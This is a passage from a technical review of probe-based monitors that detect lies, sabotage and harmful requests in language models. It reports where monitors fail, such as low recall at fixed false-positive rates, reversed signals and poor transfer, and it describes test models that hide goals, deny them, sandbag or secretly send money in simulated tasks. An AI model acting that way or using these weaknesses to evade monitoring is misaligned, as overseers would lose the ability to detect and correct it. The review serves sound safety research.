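| Denied knowledge | The model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown that it does |

These lies often can't be detected from the text alone. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer.

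The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The researchers then scored each test reply by its average activation, about two-thirds of the way through the model. They compared several kinds of probe:

- logistic regression, a linear probe
- a polynomial probe, which also uses products of pairs of inputs
- a two-direction probe, with one direction for truth and one for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, so that it doesn't mistake "not" for a sign of lying
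- a direction-removal probe, which repeatedly finds a linear direction that detects lies and deletes it

They also estimated a ceiling for each test set by training a probe on half of it and testing on the other half. In the table, the result for the original activations comes before the one for SAE features:

| Test set | Logistic, AUROC | Polynomial, AUROC | Two-direction, AUROC | Logistic, recall | Ceiling, AUROC |
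|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 93% / 86% | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 22% / 11% | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 32% / 29% | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 32% / 13% | 0.79 / 0.76 |

### Equal performance near chance

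The logistic probe's scores differ by at most 0.05 between the two versions, but this is only weak evidence that the SAE kept the information about lying. If a probe can't use that information in the original activations, its score would be about the same even if the SAE destroyed half of it. The ceilings are more informative because they are well above chance on three of the test sets and almost the same for both versions. The features together therefore seem to keep most of what a linear probe could use.

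Unlike the other probes, the ceiling probes read tokens after an added question, "Was your last response deceptive?", and the answer "No". The question doesn't explain their higher scores, because probes that read the same tokens but were trained only on the general data scored between 0.41 and 0.58. Most of the difference came from training on examples of the relevant kind of lie.

None of this is evidence for single-feature alarms, since every SAE probe could combine weak signals from the whole dictionary.

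The recall figures are also misleading, because they use a default threshold with no limit on false alarms. If the scores for lies and honest replies form bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.67 and 93% recall also flagged about 80% of honest replies. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would catch about 4% of the lies. On denied knowledge, recall fell from 32% with the dense probe to 13% with SAE features because the SAE probe raised fewer alarms overall. By the same calculation, the dense probe flagged about 53% of honest replies and the SAE probe about 34%, so both flagged honest replies more often than lies.

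Liars' Bench collected lies from four models, and Gemma 2 27B is not one of them, so it was presumably processing other models' lies. This matters most for gender secret, where only the fine-tuned models learned the user's gender. Any signal in Gemma 2's activations there probably came from the wording or topic of the conversations.

The mismatch can't fully explain the low scores, because some scores were also low on Mistral Small 3.1, one of the benchmark's own models. At the same relative depth, the dense linear probe reached 0.84 on the convincing game but only 0.56 on gender secret, 0.31 on harm-pressure choice and 0.13 on denied knowledge. The ceilings for Mistral ranged from 0.82 to 1.00.

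A more likely cause is that the training lies differed too much from the test lies. The detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which were poor at detecting spontaneous lies (AUROC 0.53–0.72), were also trained on DolusChat. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on another Liars' Bench dataset, in which models lie about simple facts when instructed to. With the most data and access to the model's layers, AUROC averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on others. Increasing the training set from 100 to 3,000 transcripts of the same kind slightly lowered performance on the others, perhaps because the probes learned more details specific to instructed lies.

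### Why scores can fall far below chance

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe scores an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie in 87% of pairs. The probe detects a real difference between the groups but labels them the wrong way round. The Bonn researchers suggest that the model represents plain fabrications and false denials made under safety pressure in opposite ways.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, point to a simpler possibility. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge were denials of knowing the answer, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that calls every denial a lie, without reading any activations, therefore has an AUROC of

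$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{125}{139} - \frac{135}{2000}\right) \approx 0.92$$

A rule that treats denials as signs of honesty scores 0.08. A probe could easily learn a similar rule from training data in which lies are confident false claims and admissions of ignorance are honest. The original benchmark reports 0.12 for a Llama probe, which is close to what that rule would produce.

The choice of layer can also reverse the result. Al Zami and colleagues trained two Llama probes on the same data and tested them on denied knowledge. The probe at layer 20 scored 0.109, while the one at layer 40, the middle layer, scored 0.936. A change of sign in the probes' response to denials would produce this pattern. With the threshold set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, even the better probe caught none of the 139 lies.

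To control for wording, they looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Among these 78 lies and 112 honest replies, the middle-layer probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. About one in forty random directions scored 0.733 or higher, so this result is not far above what chance can produce. The lies and the honest replies also answered different questions, so a direction can separate them by topic. The evidence that this probe detects lying itself is therefore modest.

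Al Zami and colleagues also tried to detect whether a model could answer the question. They gave each model questions it could answer and questions nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as a direction. On identically worded replies, this direction scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, above nearly all random directions. For Gemma 3, it scored 0.585, no better than random directions, although that test had only 34 lies.

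Reversing a probe that scores below chance would not produce a general lie detector. On Mistral, it would raise the AUROC from 0.13 to 0.87 for denied knowledge but lower it from 0.84 to 0.16 for the convincing game, so a developer would have to know which kind of lie to expect. The reversed probe might also mostly detect denials, and so raise false alarms whenever the model honestly said it didn't know something.

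### Removing one direction after another

Direction removal is meant to test whether a single direction contains the whole signal. The researchers train a linear classifier, delete its direction from the activations, and train another on what remains. If $w$ is the classifier's direction, with length 1, each round replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

On the convincing game, the next classifier scored an AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral with the first direction removed, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary logistic probe. For Gemma 2's original activations, both scores were 0.67. If the first direction contained all the information about deception, the next classifier would do no better than chance. The Bonn team concludes that the representation of deception is partly distributed.

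This is indirect evidence at best. The team reports one score per test set, not how the scores changed from round to round. Most of the other test sets add little, because a score already near chance cannot fall much. On denied knowledge, the scores for Mistral stayed at 0.14–0.15. The paper calls this near chance, but scores this low mean that the reversed signal also survived removal.

The test also counts directions in the activation rather than SAE features. In the earlier invented example, twenty-five independent features were each slightly stronger on harmful prompts. The best linear probe for that concept adds them together. Deleting this one direction removes the entire difference between the two groups' averages, so the next linear classifier would score 0.5. The test would count one direction for the concept, although no single feature could detect it reliably.

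The opposite error is possible too. A signal can survive because the first classifier was trained on limited data and its direction only partly matched the difference between lies and honest replies. The next classifier may also rely on another cue, such as the style of a role-play. To find out whether a single-feature alarm would miss these lies, researchers would need to train k-sparse probes on each test set and measure how performance grows with $k$.

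### Training on 163,016 transcripts

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, report much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 types. Half of the transcripts are honest. In the other half, the final reply contradicts something that was clear from the conversation or is common knowledge. About three-quarters of the transcripts came from existing datasets. The researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and either a true or a false reply.

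They compared four kinds of probe:

- a linear probe on the last token, averaged over six layers
- a small neural network used in the same way
- a covariance probe, which measures how activations vary together across tokens and layers
- a small transformer that reads many tokens and all six layers

All four read the original activations, so the study doesn't show whether SAE features would have done as well.

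The main test was detecting sabotage by AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, and in half the runs the agent also has secret instructions to send $5,000 to another account. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". They counted every step from the start of the secret task onward as a positive case.

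The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The table shows recall at a 1% false-positive rate for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra:

| Probe | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Small neural network | 30.5% | 39.2% |
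| Covariance probe | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Small transformer | 61.2% | 29.9% |

The more complex probes did far better on Kimi K3 but worse on Nemotron. It's unclear how much of the gain on Kimi K3 came from nonlinearity, because the best two probes also used more tokens. On a third model, Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe caught 73% of sabotage steps.

A probe could score well on this test by detecting only the secret instructions, which are in the agent's prompt but hidden from the text monitors. To guard against this, the researchers counted steps before the sabotage as negative cases. On the Qwen runs, a detector that recognised only the instructions would score about 0.83. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be too low to be useful, because 35% of the negative steps came from runs with the same instructions.

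### Lies that the text doesn't reveal

The researchers also tested eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B that pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They compared these lies with the same models' honest denials of goals they didn't have. They kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the goal, then removed that reasoning before applying the probes.

The transformer probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight models. The other three probes had medians of 0.89–0.90, so complexity made almost no difference. At a 2% false-positive rate, the transformer probe caught between 5% and 94% of the lies, depending on the model, with a median of 40%. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" worked about as well, with a median recall of 39%.

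Two of the eight models denied knowing the user's gender, much like the models in the gender-secret test. On these two, the transformer probe scored 0.81 and 0.83 and caught 48% and 25% of the lies. Detection based on each model's own answer probabilities caught 74% and 61%.

The worst result was an AUROC of 0.63, for a model that secretly gives wrong answers to maths questions. When the conversation included an example of this behaviour, the score rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such an example the model may not believe it has the hidden goal. If so, the model was not knowingly lying, so neither more features nor a nonlinear probe would have helped.

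### What could explain the difference

The two studies used different test sets, so their results don't directly conflict. Text monitors did nearly as well as probes at detecting sabotage because sabotage usually leaves evidence in the agent's actions, while denying knowledge leaves none.

More training data probably helps, but only up to a point. Increasing it from 39,000 to about 153,000 transcripts raised the AUROC on sabotage for every probe and model tested, usually by less than 0.03. With 3,000 transcripts, results varied widely between random samples of the data, and the Bonn team used only 1,000 from DolusChat.

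The evidence on whether more varied training data helps is mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues found little benefit from including more types when the total number of transcripts was fixed. In the Bonn study, mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best choice. But Al Zami and colleagues found that Llama probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on all but the test dataset averaged 0.850. Combining these datasets may have helped because they differ more than the three kinds of lie in DolusChat.

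The design of the probe contributed too. Seven of the eight models with hidden goals came from an earlier study by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75. The transformer probe reached 0.94 in a similar test. Linear probes trained on the FAR.AI data scored between 0.74 and 0.86 when they read only one of the four deeper layers. Combining layers and tokens therefore accounts for about half of the improvement from 0.75 to 0.94 if the comparison is with the best of these layers, and all of it if the comparison is with the worst.

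None of these improvements has yet produced a monitor that works reliably on Liars' Bench. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors on the benchmark's own models, setting thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. Averaged across the datasets, every detector missed more than half of the lies on every model.

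## Monitoring a subspace or a set of directions instead of one feature

A dense probe trained on one kind of lie often misses another kind, even when the activations contain a signal for both. One remedy is to restrict the probe to a few directions, chosen because they seem likely to keep their meaning in new settings. Another is to run several monitors and combine their alarms.

### How a subspace monitor works

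The first remedy is a subspace monitor, which a developer can build in four steps:

1. Collect activations from the training texts and rescale each number to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find the principal components of these activations. The first is the direction along which they vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to all earlier ones.
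3. Keep a subset $S$ of the components and project each activation onto them, which means computing how far it extends along each one.
4. Train a linear classifier on those few numbers.

If $p_i$ is the direction of component $i$ and $a_i$ its weight, the score for a rescaled activation $x$ is

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i\,(p_i \cdot x) + b = \Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i\,p_i\Big) \cdot x + b$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary dense linear probe, so a subspace monitor can never beat the best possible dense probe. Its possible advantage is that the classifier cannot learn training-set patterns outside the chosen components. Like SAE features, principal components can be found without labels, but they aren't sparse, since every text has some positive or negative value on every component.

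### From role-play to insider trading

Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Their training data were 231 replies (172 deceptive, 59 honest) from role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. They averaged the layer-15 activations over each reply and kept the first 100 principal components.

They used two difficult test sets. In one, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and decides whether to report this honestly. In the other, the model follows an instruction to do badly on some tasks (sandbagging). An easier third set, in which the trader has to confirm an earlier lie, left little room for improvement because the ordinary dense probe already had an AUROC of 0.874. These are the AUROCs on the two hard sets:

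| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components picked by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components picked with test-domain labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test domain, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the 100 components contain a good signal for both kinds of deception. The ordinary probe did badly because it learned the wrong direction from role-play.

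To find a better subset, Yoo and Skapars started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test domain, until no addition raised it by more than 0.001. They still fitted the classifier's weights only on role-play data, and they scored it on test-domain examples that the search had not used. The search kept an average of 15 components for the insider trading report, 14 for sandbagging and 8 for the easier set.

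This shows that a good subset exists, but the search can't be used to catch new kinds of deception because it needs labelled examples of them. A developer with those examples could do slightly better by training on them directly.

The method in the second row of the table needs no such labels. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. This closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the label-guided search on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

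Neither monitor would be reliable in use. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then at a 1% false-positive rate the 19 components would catch about 26% of the false insider trading reports and about 4% of the sandbagging. Even the label-guided subsets would catch only about 40% and 17%.

It's also unclear how much the descriptions contributed. As a control, the researchers used the 19 components with the most variance, which did much worse. But the first 12 components include nine of the ten that the role-play probe weighted most heavily, and those transferred badly. Random sets of 19 from the 100 components would be a fairer comparison because they would usually contain few of those.

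### Why the heaviest weights transfer badly

Yoo and Skapars tried keeping only the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe, but this worked about as poorly as using the full activation.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two independent components each have a standard deviation of 1. The first is a surface cue, such as opening with "No", and in role-play it separates lies from honest replies by 3 standard deviations. The second is evasiveness, which separates them by 1. A linear classifier would weight the two components 3 to 1 and reach an AUROC of 0.99. Now suppose that in a new setting the surface cue varies just as much but is unrelated to lying. The same classifier would reach only 0.59, because it still gives the cue three times as much weight as evasiveness. A classifier that used evasiveness alone would reach 0.76 in both settings.

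Ranking components by their weights in a probe trained on the test domain did not work reliably either. It did well on insider trading but scored below chance on sandbagging. Some components may point toward lies in role-play and away from them in sandbagging, or the reverse. Such a component would rank high on sandbagging data, but its weight, learned from role-play, would have the wrong sign.

The language model's descriptions partly fit this account. The two most heavily weighted components contrasted denials with admissions, mainly through explicit wording, and the language model scored them 3 and 4. A component that contrasted deflecting questions with giving details scored 6, and the label-guided search picked it for both hard test sets. But for both sets the search also picked a component about medical leave versus project updates, which scored only 3.

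A broader study of truthfulness supports the idea that probes mix general and specific directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of true and false statements, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and facts about fictional characters. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but it did barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, including sycophantic lies.

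The researchers repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction. They first found several directions that worked for every kind and, after removing those, found others that worked for only one. Training a probe on a single kind does not push it toward the general directions.

They could also explain almost exactly which probes would transfer. For probes with directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, they computed

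$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on kind A worked on kind B, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Cosine similarity counts all 8,192 dimensions equally, although the activations vary appreciably in fewer than 100.

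A developer can't use the formula for an unknown kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind. The probe trained on all the kinds was also tested only on kinds in its training data. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as varied as possible, but caution that probes may still miss new kinds of deception.

### Is harm one direction or many?

A developer could also train a separate probe for each kind of harm. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) did this for 55 categories, including weapons, employment scams and racial hatred. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and trained a linear probe for each category at each layer, using ten harmful questions and ten ordinary instructions. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy.

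To measure how many dimensions the 55 directions spanned, they used singular value decomposition. It finds perpendicular directions that account for as much as possible of a set of vectors. If $\sigma_k$ is the size of the $k$-th one, the effective number of dimensions is the smallest $m$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{55} \sigma_k^2} \ge 0.95$$

In every layer but one, $m$ was 1. The 55 probes were therefore almost copies of a single probe.

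This may be because every probe was trained to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions, so each could rely on whatever generally distinguishes the two, including style. The model could also represent all harm along one direction, but the training data are a simpler explanation. The probes seem to have learned little about their own categories. When Shah and colleagues clustered the directions, the clusters didn't match the dataset's broader groups of harms. In text from another dataset, the weapons probe at one layer and the data-theft probe at another shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". To find directions specific to weapons, one could train a probe to separate questions about weapons from questions about other harms.

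The study also contains evidence that a single direction doesn't capture all of the signal. After the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes still reached an average accuracy of about 87%. But with only 20 prompts per probe, the first direction was probably imprecise, so removing it would leave some of the signal behind. The accuracy figures may also be too high. A 10% test split of 20 prompts would be two prompts, so the researchers presumably tested on held-out tokens from prompts whose other tokens were used for training.

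Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, ran a similar removal test with more data. The study covered 12 small models, fitting each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and testing it on other datasets. One direction per model reached an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. In the four chat models, removing that direction and fitting another lowered the average AUROC to 0.598, so most of the signal lay along one direction.

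However, the direction depended on how Llorente-Saguer combined the tokens. Taking the maximum of each number across a prompt's tokens gave one direction, and reading only the last token gave another, about 73 degrees away in the same layer. Removing the last-token direction changed the AUROC of detection based on maxima by no more than 0.02. Harmful and harmless prompts apparently differ along both directions, and each method picks up a different one. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction that suits its method, which may not be the feature the model uses.

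A single direction can also contain separable parts. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, one triggered by harmful requests and the other by requests that concern the model itself. Their directions were about 75 degrees apart, and removing either direction mainly reduced the matching kind of refusal. The usual "refusal direction", which comes from comparing harmful with ordinary prompts, overlapped with both, but much more with the one for harmful requests.

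These directions can move when a developer trains the model further. In the Gemma 3 family, the harm direction from the version without chat training caught 18% of harmful prompts in the chat version at a 1% false-positive rate, while a newly fitted direction caught 75%. In the three other families Llorente-Saguer tested, reusing the old direction lowered the detection rate by at most about seven percentage points. A developer should therefore retest a monitor after each round of fine-tuning, however many directions it uses.

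### Rewriting a probe in SAE features

A developer with a working dense probe might want to turn it into a short list of readable features. Each feature's contribution to the probe's score is its strength times its alignment with the probe, $w \cdot d_j$. The simplest approach is to pick the features with the largest alignment, whether positive or negative.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features that best match a probe also drive the model's behaviour. The probe separated true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B with an AUROC of 0.98, even when the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by alignment with the probe, then by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model between answering "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in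 common, though chance would give fewer than one.

They then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by contribution to the score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the strongest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% |
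| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The changes did not make the model more honest. In a test of 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features seem to push the model toward saying "True", regardless of whether that is correct.

A monitor can use features that reliably accompany a behaviour even if they don't cause it. A feature that aligns well with the probe may still contribute almost nothing to its score, because alignment doesn't reflect how often or how strongly the feature fires. Only three of the 16 features chosen by contribution were among the 16 most aligned. Someone shortening a probe to a few features should take into account how strongly they fire, although Tiwari and colleagues did not test how well such a short list would detect false statements.

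The features a probe weights most can also depend on arbitrary training choices. Tiwari and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe several times, varying only how strongly they penalised large weights. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features it weighted most changed almost completely between the weakest and strongest penalties. This is another reason to be careful about interpreting a dense probe's largest weights.

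A probe can rely mostly on information that an SAE's features don't capture. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same method on a probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's features contributed 26% of the probe's average score margin, and the reconstruction error contributed the other 74%. Removing the features most aligned with the probe barely changed its decisions on the original activations. A monitor built only on the features would lose most of the margin, but it wouldn't necessarily fail, since a smaller margin can still separate the cases if the noise has also shrunk.

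### Joining alarms with "any" or "all"

The simplest way to combine monitors is to apply a rule to their alarms. An "any" rule flags a text if at least one monitor fires. An "all" rule requires every monitor to fire, which lowers both recall and false alarms. One can also average the monitors' scores and apply one threshold.

Which rule works best depends on whether the monitors respond to the same harmful texts or different ones. The next table compares the rules for two invented monitors whose scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the first column, both monitors score every harmful text 2 standard deviations higher, on average, than harmless texts. In the second, each monitor scores a different half of the harmful texts 4 standard deviations higher and scores the other half the same as harmless texts. The thresholds give each rule a total false-positive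 rate of 1%.

| Rule | Recall, both respond to every case | Recall, each responds to half |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 37% | 48% |
| Any | 49% | 92% |
| All | 58% | 10% |
| Average of scores | 69% | 69% |

The second column resembles feature splitting, where the "any" rule is clearly best and the "all" rule does very badly. When every feature carries weak evidence about every case, averaging is best because it uses how strongly each monitor responds.

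On artificial data, *Beyond a Bag of Features* found another problem with "all" rules. When two concepts occurred in the same input, some of the features that fired for each concept alone did not fire, and few new ones did. An alarm that required both a "weapon" feature and an "instructions" feature could therefore miss a request for weapon instructions, even if each feature worked well on its own.

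Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested both rules on a small grammatical task unrelated to harm. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Each SAE alarm used one feature that fires when a particular name is the right answer. Munigety combined these alarms with a hand-written rule that finds the name mentioned only once.

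The SAE alarms caught every case. Averaged over five features, their false-positive rate was 1% on familiar sentences, 3% with new places and objects, and 4% with a new sentence structure. Requiring the hand-written rule to agree removed all the false positives without reducing recall. But the hand-written rule alone was perfect on these sentences, so adding the SAE alarm did not improve the results, although Munigety presents this as a benefit of combining independent monitors.

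When Munigety assumed a more realistic 5% failure rate for the hand-written rule, requiring both the rule and the SAE alarm to fire limited recall to 94%. Raising the threshold on the SAE alarm alone worked better, with 99% recall and no measured false positives. The "any" rule became the cheapest option only when errors were very common, at 20% of queries. This assumes that a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42.

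Munigety also tested eight names absent from the SAE's training data. The strongest response to each name came from one of three features outside the ten selected earlier, and each of the three was strongest for two to four names. A set of feature alarms for known dangerous chemicals could similarly lack the features that respond most strongly when someone asks about a new one.

No published study appears to have tested an "any" or "all" combination of single-feature alarms for harm. Bricken and colleagues tested something similar, a decision tree built from three bioweapons features, and it did worse than a weighted sum of many features. Shah and colleagues used an "any" rule for harm, but with dense probes, taking the highest score among their 55. They tested it on harmful requests from HarmBench and on school maths problems. Average accuracy across layers was 65% on Llama, where guessing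 would give 50%. On Qwen2-7B, the combined probes labelled many of the harmful requests safe. The 55 probes had nearly the same direction, so they would tend to miss the same requests, and combining them could add little.

A useful test of single-feature alarms would hold the total false-positive rate fixed and include kinds of harm that weren't used to choose the features. It would also compare the "any" rule with a k-sparse probe on the same features, to show whether learned weights are worth the extra labels.

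### Averaging a probe with a text classifier

The best evidence for combining monitors comes from pairing a dense probe with a separate language model that reads the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this to block jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and fine-tuned two smaller models as text classifiers. They tested these on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to find jailbreaks, with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

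The probe alone did almost as well as the better text classifier. Averaging the two scores blocked considerably more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two text classifiers helped only a little. The probe's scores were less correlated with the better text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, which probably explains the difference. If two equally good monitors have correlation $\rho$ within each class, averaging them multiplies the gap between harmful and harmless scores, measured in standard deviations, by

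$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

If two monitors each catch 37% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate, averaging their scores raises this to 39% when their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9 and to 49% when it is 0.5. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

The probe combines many directions because it reads every layer of the model. When it read fewer layers, more attacks got through. Hollinsworth and colleagues' simpler lie detectors average one probe per layer, using only the probes that fitted the training data well enough.

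In the version that Anthropic tested on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the text classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. During December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The probe's threshold has to be this low because the classifier can't correct the probe's misses if it never receives them.

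This arrangement uses about an eighth as much computation as Anthropic's earlier two-stage system, which used only text classifiers. The evidence that it catches more attacks is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier system. At the earlier rate, they would have expected to find between one and two, so the difference could easily be chance. The new system also flagged slightly more real traffic (0.050% against 0.036%), and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

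## Nonlinear monitors and the limits of any probe

As in the earlier example about lying, a linear probe for harm can't use a direction that indicates harm in some texts and harmlessness in others. Suppose, as another invented example, that a model represents two properties of a request, each as +1 or −1: whether the request concerns a poison or its antidote, and whether the user wants to make that substance stronger or weaker.

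| | Stronger (+1) | Weaker (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poison (+1) | harmful | harmless |
| Antidote (−1) | harmless | harmful |

If $a$ and $b$ are the two properties, a linear probe's score is $w_1a + w_2b + c$. The scores of the two harmful requests add up to $2c$, and so do the scores of the two harmless ones, so no threshold can have both harmful scores above it and both harmless scores below it. The product $ab$ separates the two pairs because it is +1 for both harmful requests and −1 for both harmless ones.

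If requests to strengthen a poison, weaken a poison, strengthen an antidote and weaken an antidote are equally common, a linear probe can catch half of the harmful ones without false alarms by flagging only requests to strengthen a poison. Its AUROC is still 0.5 because it ranks requests to weaken an antidote below all the others. An alarm on one sparse feature has the same limit, but two features, one for each harmful combination, could catch every harmful request.

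A linear probe can sometimes detect harm that depends on two properties. If a text is harmful only when it both names a weapon and asks for instructions, the probe can add the two signals and use a threshold that only their sum exceeds. The model may also have combined the properties in an earlier layer and represented the result as its own direction. How often real harm resembles the table is therefore an empirical question.

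### Polynomial classifiers

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe with terms that capture such combinations. Their truncated polynomial classifier averages the activations over a prompt's tokens to get $x$, then computes

$$s_n(x) = b + w \cdot x + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot x)^k$$

The part before the sums is an ordinary linear probe. Each later term measures $x$ along 64 learned directions $u_{k,r}$, raises the results to the power $k$, and adds them with learned weights $\lambda_{k,r}$. Squares are enough to produce a product, because $ab = \frac{1}{4}(a+b)^2 - \frac{1}{4}(a-b)^2$. Two directions would therefore solve the poison example.

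The 64 directions keep the classifier small. Each activation in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so giving every ordered pair its own weight would take almost 29 million weights. The whole classifier up to degree five has 1.4 million.

The researchers fit the linear probe, freeze it, and train the squared term to correct its errors. Then they freeze that term and train the next. Stopping at any degree therefore leaves a usable classifier, which was not reliably true when they trained all the terms together.

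This also lets the classifier stop early on easy prompts. After each term, it converts its score into a probability of harm. It stops if the probability is below $\tau$ or above $1-\tau$, and otherwise computes the next term. With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, it would stop after the linear term on a prompt at 0.97 and continue on one at 0.6. Early stopping often matched the full polynomial with little more compute than a linear probe. But if the linear probe is confidently wrong about a prompt, the classifier stops before computing the later terms that might correct the error.

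Oldfield and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix, a set of about 87,000 prompts that includes many jailbreaks, and tested on 1,700 others. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | Linear probe | Neural network of the same size | Polynomial, degree five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
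| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points and the neural network by 0.09 to 0.71. These margins are small, since one percentage point of accuracy on this test set is 17 prompts. On Llama, a simpler probe that used only products of pairs did even better, at 84.78. For some kinds of harm, such as revealing private information about individuals, the polynomial's accuracy was almost 10 points higher than the linear probe's, but each category contains only a fraction of the test prompts.

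All these probes scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on held-out prompts from the training set. The difference between the two sets of prompts therefore lowered scores far more than the choice of a linear probe did.

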